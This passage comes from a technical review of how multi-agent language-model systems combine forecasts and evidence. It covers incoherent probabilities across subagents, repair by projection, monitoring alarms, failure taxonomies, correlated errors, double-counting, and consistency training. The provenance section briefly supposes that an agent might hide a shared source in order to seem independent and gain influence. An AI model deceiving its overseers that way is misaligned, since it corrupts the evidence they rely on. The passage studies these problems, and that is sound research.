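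The planners in the table avoided this problem because they could question specialists repeatedly and then submitted all the final numbers themselves. GPT-5.5 removed the incoherence in all 200 of its runs, with or without guidance about coherence. However, a planner that writes every number in one context can make them add up with simple arithmetic. Nobody knew the outcomes yet, so we can't tell from this test whether the planners' forecasts were better. When a Haiku planner could only choose the specialists and write their briefs, it roughly halved the residual compared with random assignment, but all 20 of its groups were still incoherent.

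Projection reached zero without extra model calls, but Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison favours it. The program received the constraint as an input, while the prompt-based methods had to infer it from ordinary language.

### The effect on forecasts and bets

Of the 1,876 assembled answers, Kotawala could score 1,770 against known outcomes. Projection lowered their average Brier score by 0.018.

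Kotawala also simulated a bettor who divides a fixed sum among the outcomes in proportion to the stated probabilities, and scored each bet by the logarithm of the share placed on the winner. Projection raised this score by an average of 0.115 per bet, which corresponds to a payout about 12% larger. For the 1,252 bets with exactly one winning outcome, the gain was 0.168. But the gain shrank to 0.006, too little to distinguish from zero, for bettors whose own rule made the probabilities coherent before they bet.

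The gain comes from how projection removes the excess, not from avoiding a sure loss, since the proportional bettor's shares also add up to one. On the startup question, proportional betting puts shares of 0.16, 0.29, 0.27 and 0.28 on the four sectors, while projection puts 0.015, 0.355, 0.295 and 0.335. Projection therefore pays more if one of the three favourites wins, but about 90% less if the first sector does. With the stronger models, projection still improved the Brier score, by 0.012, but the confidence interval for the betting gain included zero.

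An operator can also use the residual as an alarm, but must separate persistent incoherence from sampling noise. If a system's long-run averages are coherent and each probability is the average of *K* answers, each average has a variance of at most 1/(4*K*), so noise can produce an average squared residual of at most *m*/(4*K*). Kotawala's test multiplies together one factor for each group of questions, and the factor is large when the squared residual is well above that limit. If the operator raises the alarm once the product exceeds 1/α, the chance of a false alarm is at most α, however long the monitoring lasts.

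With α set to 0.0001, the test flagged the separate answers of Llama after 16 groups, GPT-5.4 nano after 177 and GPT-5.4 mini after 422. It did not flag Haiku's within 603 groups. But the test's allowance for noise is large, so a system can pass and still be quite incoherent. For pairs of questions with eight answers each, the allowance is 0.0625, which corresponds to a residual of 0.25.

### Failures in working agent teams

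Kotawala's experiments mostly simulate how a system might divide up questions. Working agent teams more often write code or do research, and their output contains few probabilities from which to compute a residual. Researchers instead read records of failed runs and classify what went wrong.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven frameworks for building teams of agents. Their taxonomy sorts 14 kinds of failure into three categories: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures to check the result. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that Cemri's team developed the taxonomy from 150 records with expert annotators, who agreed closely on the labels (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The full collection has more than 1,600 records.

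Agent Communications Vault's summary of an early version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* reports that 37% of failures were between agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the same taxonomy, reports 32.3% and breaks that figure down.

| Failure between agents | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's actions contradict its reasoning | 13.2% |
| An agent drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
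| An agent fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| An agent restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| An agent ignores another's input | 1.9% |
| An agent doesn't pass on relevant information | 0.8% |

The heading overstates how much harm comes from dividing up the work. A single agent can also contradict its own reasoning or drift from a task. Only the failures to ask for, use or pass on information, about 9.5% in total, clearly depend on having separate agents. But missing or mistaken checks of the result account for another 17.3%, and some of those may have let through pieces that didn't fit together. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system, because accidents can happen even when every component works as designed.

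*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes in more detail how agents act on unchecked assumptions. It sorts descriptions of failed team runs on puzzles into 16 themes. In one theme, with 109 descriptions, agents made moves without confirming the layout, most often in a cube puzzle. In another, with 64, they stated incorrect counts without confirming them. The classification is less reliable than Cemri and colleagues' because human annotators' agreement on whether agents had established the shared facts was only 0.40.

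Prediction markets come closer to Kotawala's setting. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes individual markets on which different team designs failed. In a pipeline, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found any substantial evidence. In a team whose members criticised one another's forecasts, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. These examples don't show how often either failure occurs.

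### Shared and separate context

Developers disagreed in 2025 about whether to divide work among agents at all. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised most people not to. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl, 2025) describes a session in which co-founder Walden Yan argued that information gets lost between agents, as in a game of telephone. Yan's example was a copy of the video game Flappy Bird. In Floyd's retelling (*Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*), two agents that couldn't see each other's work produced parts that didn't match, and giving both agents the full task didn't solve the problem.

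The description of the full task doesn't include the choices each subagent makes while working. Suppose one subagent writes a booking form that saves appointment times in local time, and another writes a reminder service that reads them as universal time. Both programs pass their own tests, but customers get their reminders at the wrong hour. Neither subagent would think to mention its assumption unless it knew the other also had to choose a time standard.

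Cognition (2026) still warned in April 2026 that parallel agents make implicit choices about style and unusual cases, but it had begun to use several agents in a few specific ways. In these arrangements, according to gu-log's *multi-agent*, only one agent writes and the others advise. One arrangement uses a reviewer that starts without the writer's context and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. So separate context can help with checking, even where it causes problems in writing.

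In June 2025, Anthropic reported a large benefit from separate contexts. In *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The subagents could divide up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

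Anthropic explains that such systems work mainly because they spend enough tokens on the problem, so this was not a comparison at equal cost. *ToMAS* (2026) reviews tests that do equalise cost or computation and concludes that the simpler system generally performs better. ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude* notes that subagents without detailed briefs duplicated work or left gaps. Anthropic's later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, describes teams that lost context at every handoff and spent more tokens on coordination than on the work.

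LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* reconciles the two companies' positions by observing that tasks that mostly involve reading are easier to divide than writing tasks. Kotawala's dichotomy theorem suggests a more exact distinction, based on whether the parts of a task constrain each other. Subagents can compile lists of different companies' directors separately and still produce a consistent whole, because one list places almost no restriction on another. Two parts of a program usually have to fit together. Reading tasks can have constraints too. The startup specialists each wrote only a number, and their answers still conflicted.

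Kotawala compared separate and shared contexts directly for probability forecasts. When models answered related questions separately, their average Brier score was 0.220. Projection improved it to 0.208, but asking a model for all the related answers together improved it to 0.153. Seeing the related questions evidently helped the models to forecast, beyond making their probabilities add up. An orchestrator that can keep linked questions in one context probably should, unless the subagents need different documents or there is too much material for one of them to read.

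### Finding the constraints in free text

When an orchestrator does split linked questions, projection can repair the answers only if someone supplies the constraints, and subagents writing ordinary prose may leave the links unstated. Suppose one subagent in the merger example writes that the regulator will probably object, and another writes that staff should expect large bonuses. To detect the tension, a program needs the information that bonuses depend on the share price, which depends on the merger, which depends on the regulator.

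Kotawala names three partial solutions: a classifier that compares questions in pairs, a planner that must declare its questions in a fixed format, and a log of what agents send whenever they call a tool. The classifier could discover that no two sectors can both win the startup question, but not that one of the four must win, because that depends on the whole list. Knowing that no two can both win would be enough to catch a total probability of 2.5, since the total can't exceed one. It wouldn't catch a total that is too low, as on a question about health emergencies that the World Health Organization would declare in 2026, where three specialists' probabilities added up to only 0.71.

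The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of statements. A hundred statements make 4,950 pairs, and a program that looked for constraints on three statements would also have to consider 161,700 triples.

Mistakes in this step can do more harm than the original incoherence. One subagent might give a merger a 0.6 chance of closing this year, and another a 0.8 chance of closing within twelve months. Both could be right, but if a classifier treated the two questions as the same, projection would move both answers to 0.7 and make each less accurate.

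*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents keep their beliefs in an explicit graph instead of leaving them implicit in text. Agents would record the evidence and source for each change, and a filter could reject changes with weak support. A program that looks for contradictions could then compare explicit beliefs, though the system would still need a way to identify the logical links between them.

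A capable planner might find those links itself. Kotawala suggests this as the alternative to projection when nobody has specified the constraints, and GPT-5.5's success without guidance is encouraging. But each of GPT-5.5's tasks was a single question with a set of alternative outcomes, so the planner didn't have to search a long transcript for related statements.

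## Do agents count the same evidence twice?

Even if an orchestrator finds every constraint and repairs every violation, the system can be far too confident. Suppose three subagents each conclude that a company will probably default on its debts, one from its audited accounts, one from its bank payments, and one from interviews with its suppliers. A second team reaches the same conclusion in three equally detailed reports, but all three rely on the same credit rating. Both teams are unanimous and coherent, so an orchestrator that reads only their conclusions would trust them equally.

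Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that reports alone can't always reveal an epistemic Sybil, a report that looks like another witness but adds no information to the reports already received. The name comes from the Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. Suppose yes and no start out equally likely, and two reports, each right 70% of the time, both say yes. If the second is a copy of the first, the probability of yes is 0.70. If their errors are independent, it is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. An aggregator that sees only the reports must give the same probability in both cases, so it is off by at least 0.07 in one of them.

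Coherence checks catch only some shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models judge pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, an auditor can tell that they share an error without knowing which claim is true. If both accept only the false claim, they also share an error, but the check misses it because their answers are consistent. After correcting for the models' bias towards answering yes, the researchers found that contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors.

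### What is an extra report worth?

Suppose *k* subagents estimate the same number. Each estimate has an error with variance *v*, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. To find the variance of their average, one adds up *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances and divides by *k*²:

[*kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)ρ*v*]/*k*² = *v* · [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]/*k*.

The average of *n* independent estimates has variance *v*/*n*. The correlated reports are therefore worth

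*n* = *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Five reports with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Recruiting more subagents hardly helps. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that the worth can never exceed 1/ρ, so even a thousand such reports are worth less than 1.7.

These numbers are realistic. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), the answers of five models voting as a panel had an estimated correlation of 0.52, so the panel was worth about 1.6 independent models.

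Ignoring the correlation can turn weak evidence into near-certainty. Suppose five subagents each start from even odds and give an event a probability of 0.7. An orchestrator that treats their reports as independent raises the 7-to-3 odds to the fifth power and gets a probability of 0.986. Counting them as 1.5 independent reports gives roughly 0.78.

That last figure is only approximate, because the formula describes the variance of an average and doesn't determine how often a majority will be right. With three voters, that also depends on how often all three are right at once, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Unanimously Bullish*. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for the share of yes votes. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), the formula applies directly to average errors only if all the judges' errors have the same variance.

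### Copies, shared sources and shared weights

Agents' reports can be correlated for several reasons. Suppose an orchestrator asks five subagents to estimate the cost of repairing a building from a surveyor's written survey. If one subagent reads the survey and the other four repeat its estimate, the four copies add no evidence. If all five read the survey, their individual reading errors tend to cancel out, but the surveyor's mistakes remain in every estimate. If the subagents are instances of one model, they may also all misread the same table in the same way because they share the same weights.

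Bara puts this into a formula. Let σ² be the variance of the surveyor's error, ν² the variance of a subagent's reading error, and γ the correlation between two subagents' reading errors. The correlation between two estimates is then

ρ = (σ² + γν²)/(σ² + ν²).

The table shows what the estimates are worth if the surveyor's error and the reading errors have the same variance.

| | 4 estimates | 32 estimates | Upper limit |
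|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one estimate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One survey, reading errors with γ = 0.6 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| One survey, independent reading errors | 1.60 | 1.94 | 2 |
| A separate survey for each, independent reading errors | 4 | 32 | None |

So an orchestrator would give 32 readings of one survey too much weight if it counted them separately, and somewhat too little if it treated them all as a single reading.

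### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara first checked the mathematics with a simulation without language models. A program drew sources and reports at random from the model above, then combined the reports into an estimate with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the truth 95% of the time. The simulation assumes the correlations, so it can confirm only that the formulas are right.

The tests on real agents measured the correlations instead. A small Haiku-class model read short memos about fictional companies and used some arithmetic on three stated figures to estimate each company's quarterly revenue. The memos were slightly wrong about the revenue. The table shows how often the interval contained the true revenue.

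| | Simulation | Real agents |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| 32 reports on one source, treated as independent | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| The same, allowing for the shared source | 95.0% | about 85% |
| The same, also allowing for shared reading errors | Not needed | about 95% |

With real agents, correcting for the shared memo was not enough, because repeated readings by the same model had correlated errors. Bara estimated this correlation, γ, at 0.72 from a separate set of 100 companies. With the measured variances, that makes ρ about 0.81, so 32 readings of a memo were worth about 1.2 independent reports, compared with 2.9 if the reading errors had been independent. Bara decided to test a correction for these correlated errors only after the correction for the shared memo had fallen short, so this result is more tentative than the rest.

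The overconfidence came from the shared source, not the number of reports. When 16 reports came from 16 different memos, treating them as independent worked as well as the more careful method, and the intervals from both methods contained the truth 92.7% of the time.

This experiment combined the agents' reports using fixed formulas, so it shows how much the agents' errors overlap, but not how a language model would weigh their reports.

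### Do different models make different mistakes?

Different models have different weights, but their errors still overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

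Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimous and wrong. Because a third of the items were among those that divided the annotators most, some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

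Zhang found an extreme case of correlated errors in daily recommendations on 24 large American stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When all three models made a recommendation on the same stock, they all recommended buying at least 95% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if they had been independent. Models that nearly always recommend buying will be right and wrong together whatever evidence they have, so the correlation may reflect a shared bias towards buying more than shared reasoning.

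Choosing models from different families may help less than one would hope. If two models accept a share *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Gorbett and colleagues read each model's judgment from its internal activity and found an average correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models in different families. At those correlations, if each model accepts 20% of false claims, two models from the same family would both accept 9.8% of them, and two from different families 8.2%. Even with independent errors, both would accept 4%. In the tests, the share was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with one method of reading the models, and 8.4% and 8.9% with another. More accurate models would reduce both the share expected from independent errors and the share added by correlation.

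### Tracking where evidence came from

One remedy is to record each report's sources, known as tracking provenance. An orchestrator can then merge the source lists so that each source appears only once, however many reports mention it. The orchestrator can't reliably infer these lists from the reports' wording. Bara tested a program that grouped reports by how similar their explanations were. For sets of four reports, changing the writing style altered the average number of groups by 1.4, while going from one source to four altered it by only 0.04.

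Models may also recognise a shared source when asked about it, yet still count it as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical papers. For the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, the initial evidence was a paper on a trial called STRIVE. GPT-5.5 correctly identified which of two further papers came from an independent trial all ten times it was asked. But in separate requests to weigh the evidence, it marked a later analysis of STRIVE as independent corroboration all five times. It did the same on two other medical topics. For two further topics, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced this error from four times in five to none, and GPT-5.5 still counted a truly independent trial as corroboration. The repeated requests used identical inputs, so the study effectively has five test cases,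 one per topic.

Training can make models use provenance more consistently. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to leave their answers unchanged when a report only relayed old evidence, and to respond to new evidence by the same amount regardless of any earlier relays. This reduced the drift caused by eight relayed reports by 89% to 91% compared with training on correct probabilities alone. For one model, the average drift was enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.73 before the extra training, and from 0.50 to 0.52 afterwards. The models also became more accurate about new evidence, so they had not learned to ignore all reports. However, the relays were labelled in the prompts, and real reports often lack such labels.

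Provenance tracking requires every agent to keep honest records. An agent that gains influence by seeming independent has a reason to hide a shared source, and a journalist may have a good reason not to name a source. Even honest records can't prove independence, because two datasets with no common ancestor may still sample the same unusual population, and few source lists include what a model learned in training.

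### When the correlation is unknown

If nobody knows how strongly two numerical estimates are correlated, covariance intersection combines them safely. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published it in 1997. If the estimates have variances *A* and *B*, treating them as independent would give a combined variance *C* with 1/*C* = 1/*A* + 1/*B*. Covariance intersection uses

1/*C* = ω/*A* + (1 − ω)/*B*,

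where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. Two copies of one estimate have the same variance, so *C* equals that variance and repetition adds no confidence.

Suppose two subagents estimate a ship's position. One has an error variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and the other has the reverse. With ω = ½, the combined variance is 1.6 in each direction, while assuming independence would give 0.8. The actual variance could be as high as 1.44 if the errors are perfectly correlated, so 0.8 may be too low. The 1.6 can't be too low, because the square of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the squares.

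The method loses information. If the errors are independent, the variance it gives for the ship's position is twice what it should be. For a single number, choosing ω to minimize the variance just keeps the better estimate and ignores the other. The method also requires the accuracy of each individual estimate, which subagents rarely state reliably. Bara notes that newer versions can use partial knowledge of how estimates overlap, and provenance records could supply that knowledge.

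### When counting once makes answers worse

A simpler rule is to count each source once. This is exactly right if all later reports are copies, but it discards anything a second independent reading adds. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured that loss and then tested how models respond when prompted to follow the rule.

In their test, a yes-or-no question has two sources, and each source produces three reports. Every report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied the correlation between reports from the same source. At 0, the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the right answer, an error in one doesn't change the probability of an error in another. At 1, they always agree. The prompt states all of these numbers, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of yes for each of the 64 possible patterns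 of reports. They measured error as the average squared distance from that probability. Their count-once rule uses only the first report from each source.

| Correlation | Exact worth of three agreeing reports | Worth by the formula | Error if each source counts once | Error if every report counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.0447 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 0.0235 | 0.0092 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 0.0117 | 0.0209 |
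| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0296 |

The formula for correlated reports slightly overestimates the strength of the evidence here, because it assumes normally distributed errors and these reports are yes or no.

At zero correlation, reports from the same source err independently, so the count-once rule loses accuracy by discarding some of them. Suppose yes and no start out equally likely and all six reports are yes. The exact probability of yes is 0.976, but the rule gives 0.775 because it uses only the earliest report from each of the two sources. Taking the majority of each source's reports instead would cut the average error at zero correlation from 0.0447 to 0.0188.

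The researchers gave four models 2,976 such problems, 744 at each level of correlation, with and without the instruction to count each source once. A positive number in the last two columns means the instruction made the model's answers worse.

| Model | Answers that followed the rule at correlation 0 | Change in error at correlation 0 | Change in error at correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 of 744 | +0.0440 | 0 |
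| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 of 744 | +0.0441 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 of 744 | +0.0295 | −0.0302 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 of 744 | −0.0140 | −0.003 |

Opus and Sol had almost no room to improve, because without the instruction their answers were already within 0.001 of the exact probability in nearly every problem. When given the instruction, they followed the rule perfectly, so their answers were wrong by as much as the rule was.

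Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of correlation, which the instruction is meant to correct. The instruction removed nearly all of this error when the reports were identical, but it caused more error than Haiku's overcounting did when they were conditionally independent.

Luna's answers improved at zero correlation, although it mostly didn't follow the rule. It usually erred by repeating the starting probability and neglecting the reports, and the instruction moved some of its answers in the right direction. Luna matched the rule in 165 problems, but in 164 of them the rule's answer was the starting probability. Its small improvement at a correlation of 1 could be chance.

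Opus and Sol reasoned briefly before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, so the differences may come from those settings as well as from the models. When the prompt gave the exact parameters, Opus and Sol matched the exact probability in all 998 problems. When it described the correlation only in words, Opus matched it in 319 and Sol in 435. A designer who doesn't know the correlation therefore can't assume that a strong model will work it out. A gentler note, which warned against counting reports too much or too little, did not raise any of the four models' average error by more than 0.0002.

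### Removing what the receiver already has

A system can remove repeated evidence before it reaches the receiver, instead of asking the receiver to discount it. Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026), in *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, built a router that does this for each receiver. When an agent's message restates a sentence from the evidence that agent holds, the router forwards the original sentence once per round to every receiver that lacks it. It drops the rest of the message, including the sender's reasoning and answer. The router recognises restated sentences by their rare words, so it makes no model calls.

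In the researchers' example, several agents diagnose a patient with chest pain after reading the same chart, which suggests a heart attack. One agent also has a normal blood test and another has unequal blood pressure in the two arms, which together point to a torn aorta. In an ordinary exchange, nearly every message repeats the chart and the diagnosis it suggests, while the router passes on only the test results.

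Belief propagation's exclusion rule has a similar purpose, but it removes only what the receiving neighbour sent, so village A's phone call could still travel around the triangular power line and back to A. The router would identify the call as evidence A already holds and drop it, whichever way it came. A and C would both send the call to village B, but B would receive only one copy.

This protection works on networks with loops, but the router's messages grow with the amount of distinct evidence, while belief propagation's stay the same size. The receiver must also work out what the evidence implies, which belief propagation computes exactly on a tree. The router doesn't remove every repeat, either. It resends a missing sentence each round, and the receiver also rereads its own last message, which may already reflect that sentence.

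Siboni and colleagues tested groups of 4 to 32 agents on three benchmarks that require agents to combine separate evidence. Compared with ordinary messages, the router raised accuracy by 39 to 77 percentage points and used 10% to 46% fewer tokens. On one benchmark, letting every restated copy through lowered accuracy from over 80% to between 42% and 53%. When the senders' reasoning and answers were restored alongside the evidence, one model's accuracy fell from 88% to 44%, so much of the benefit comes from withholding other agents' conclusions.

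The gains would probably be smaller in a typical system, because the researchers chose problems where the shared evidence leads to a wrong answer or to none. The router also can't distinguish true evidence from false, and planting a false sentence reduced accuracy. In programming or planning, agents may need one another's intermediate results, which the router would discard.

### When can communication add information?

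If every agent has the same evidence, they have nothing new to pass on. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) states this as a theorem. If the agents' private evidence, taken together, adds no information about the right answer beyond what is in the shared context, then no conversation between them can add any either, however long it is. The proof is that the agents produce the transcript from their evidence and from random choices unrelated to the answer, and processing evidence can't create information that it didn't contain.

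The words "taken together" matter because some evidence is informative only in combination, as Ada's and Baz's coin tosses were. If three agents each see one toss and the question is whether the number of heads is odd, they need all three tosses to answer it, and knowing only two doesn't help at all. A designer who compared agents only in pairs would wrongly conclude that they had no useful information to share.

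The theorem applies to an ideal reader who extracts everything from the shared context. A language model doesn't, so discussion may still help by giving it more time to work on the same evidence. But drawing more samples from one model also does this. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with shared evidence, debate scored 1.5 percentage points below a vote among separate samples that used the same number of tokens. This agrees with Choi and colleagues' comparison of debates with votes on the agents' first answers.

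Agents with private evidence can gain information from each other, but only if they disclose that evidence and combine it correctly. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence between agents, their debates scored below random guessing among the four options. Siboni and colleagues also split the evidence, and groups of 16 agents using ordinary messages were right 6% to 16% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 76% to 89% when the same models used the router.

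## Can models be trained to give consistent answers across contexts?

Routers and projection repair what modules send but don't change the modules. If the modules are instances of one model, a developer could instead train the model so that its answers in separate sessions are already consistent.

Ordinary training doesn't aim for consistency across contexts, because it scores each answer separately. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts *x* with good answers *y*, and training raises the sum of log *p*(*y* | *x*) over these pairs. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers, but each reward depends on only one prompt and its answer. If a model says in one session that a merger will close and in another that it won't, neither method compares the two answers.

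Such training can still produce consistency indirectly. If every example rewarded the correct answer, however the question was worded, the best-scoring model would answer consistently. Much of the text that models learn from does not reward correctness this way, as *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows with a small theorem. Suppose half the writers in a collection claim that coffee stunts growth and half deny it. Of those who claim it, 70% write informally, and of those who deny it, 70% write formally. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.7 after an informal question and 0.3 after a formal one. Suppose the model also trades, at those probabilities, tickets that pay $1 if the claim is true. A bookmaker can buy a ticket for $0.30 in the formal session, sell one for $0.70 in the informal session, and keep $0.40 whether or not coffee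 stunts growth.

Each number is a correct prediction of what an author with that style would write, but a user's style isn't evidence about coffee. More text from the same authors wouldn't remove the difference between the numbers. Developers train models further after this stage, so we can't use the theorem to predict how inconsistent a finished model will be.

### Scoring a group of answers together

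In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose scoring a model's answers in groups. A function φ takes several prompts and the model's separate answer to each, and returns 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. To define φ, a developer names a relation between prompts, such as "these ask the same question", and the relation their answers must then have, such as "these mean the same thing".

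Let *L* be an ordinary training score. Pres and colleagues describe three ways to combine it with φ:

| Form | What training maximises | A practical method |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | *L*, among models whose answers always fit together | Discard inconsistent answers as the model generates them |
| Penalty | *L* + λ · (average φ) | Reinforcement learning with φ as a reward |
| Projection | *L*, minus the distance from the model to the nearest consistent distribution | Sample answers, keep the consistent groups and fine-tune on them |

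The merger subagents, which gave 0.6 to both "closes" and "does not close", make the difference concrete. Call the two probabilities *p* and *q*, and let staying close to the original answers stand in for *L*. A hard constraint gives 0.5 and 0.5. A penalty minimises

(*p* − 0.6)² + (*q* − 0.6)² + λ(*p* + *q* − 1)²,

which gives *p* = *q* = (0.6 + λ)/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 1, both probabilities fall to 0.533, and with λ = 10 they fall to 0.505. The projection form first finds the nearest coherent pair, again 0.5 and 0.5, and then trains the model towards it.

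This works because φ compares stated probabilities. If it compares plain yes-or-no answers, it can reward overconfidence. Suppose a model says in 60% of sessions that the merger will close, and in 40% that it will fail to close. Those frequencies are coherent, but the sessions are independent, so two answers are compatible with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The average φ is −0.48, while a model that always predicts closing scores a perfect 0. Filtering has the same bias. Fine-tuning on only the compatible pairs would raise the 0.6 to 0.69, and a second round would raise it to 0.84, without any new evidence about the merger.

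One objection to this approach is that it only moves the difficulty into writing φ. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers are consistent is easier than writing consistent answers, and that language models can do the judging. Their own example suggests some caution. In it, a model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, and must then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period, because the rule requires opposite answers to contradictory statements. But both statements are false, since Meiji was modern Japan's first emperor and others followed him. The rule would therefore penalise a model that correctly rejected both, when it should only penalise accepting both.

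*Position* argues for a research direction and reports no new experiments. Its framework covers many existing methods, however, and some of those have results.

### Rewarding a model for leaving no Dutch book

A Dutch book gives a ready-made penalty, the profit that a bettor could guarantee against the model's answers. Dragonevskiy credits Andrews with an earlier proposal to use such penalties in training, which included no training experiments, and then ran some. The main ones used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and penalised two kinds of bet:

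|*p*(claim) + *p*(negation) − 1| / 2 and |*p*(first format) − *p*(second format)| / 2.

The formats were a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. A control model was trained on the same facts without the penalty.

In the first experiment, the penalty cut the typical profit on negations from 0.331 to 0.003. But two of the four runs achieved this by losing accuracy, and their answers to simple chains of reasoning fell to chance level. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. Some answers all moved to 0.5, while others became extreme and agreed with one another but no longer matched the facts.

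Nothing in a consistency score prevents this. Take a kind of event that happens 60% of the time, and three models that always give it 0.5, 0.6 and 1, with matching answers for its negation. All three are perfectly coherent. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.24 and 0.40, so only a score for accuracy can tell them apart. (It barely separates the first two, so training on evenly balanced questions would do little to stop a model from settling at 0.5.)

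The second experiment therefore added an anchor, a Brier penalty on claims whose truth was known. The table gives averages over ten runs for each trained model.

| | Before training | Trained on facts only | With betting penalty and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit between formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Correct answers about facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
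| Correct answers on chains of reasoning | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

Eight of the ten runs avoided collapse by the standard Dragonevskiy had set beforehand. The anchor may not be the only reason, because this experiment also used a weaker betting penalty and kept the saved version of each model that did best on accuracy and coherence together. The full-strength penalty also worked with the anchor, but saved versions were selected in the same way.

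The anchor alone wasn't enough either. Without the betting penalty, it reduced the profit on negations to 0.118, but the profit between formats stayed at 0.137. Scoring each answer for accuracy did not make the two formats agree, at least with this model and this amount of training.

Results on larger models were less stable. With the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, one run in four collapsed, though none of four later runs with adjusted penalties did. On Phi-3.5, from a different model family, the profit between formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061, and factual accuracy was higher than the control's.

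An anchor also helps only where the answers are known. Dragonevskiy gives the example of a flat-earther whose beliefs are coherent, so no one can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. Even before training, the seven-billion-parameter model had low incoherence within a format and was nearly certain on most questions, so a developer who looked only at the incoherence score could mistake dogmatism for good judgment.

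### What carries over to groups never sampled?

Training can cover only a sample of the groups of questions a system will be asked. Coherence within small groups doesn't guarantee coherence in larger ones. In the café example, any two of the three 0.8s are coherent together, so a penalty on bets about two claims would be zero, even though a bettor could guarantee a profit by combining all three. Dragonevskiy proves more generally that answers are safe from bets on at most *k* related claims exactly when they meet every consistency condition on groups of at most *k* claims.

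He therefore predicted that training on pairs would help with new pairs but not with triples. The experiments only partly supported this. One test used triples such as "A is higher than B", "B is higher than C" and "A is higher than C". Training without any bets on triples still cut the average profit on them from 0.0036 to 0.0015, while training on facts alone raised it to 0.020. For "and" relations, the profit fell only from 0.070 to 0.069 in the first experiment. The relations in the height triples had also appeared in the training pairs, so the model may have become more consistent about particular words without learning a general rule.

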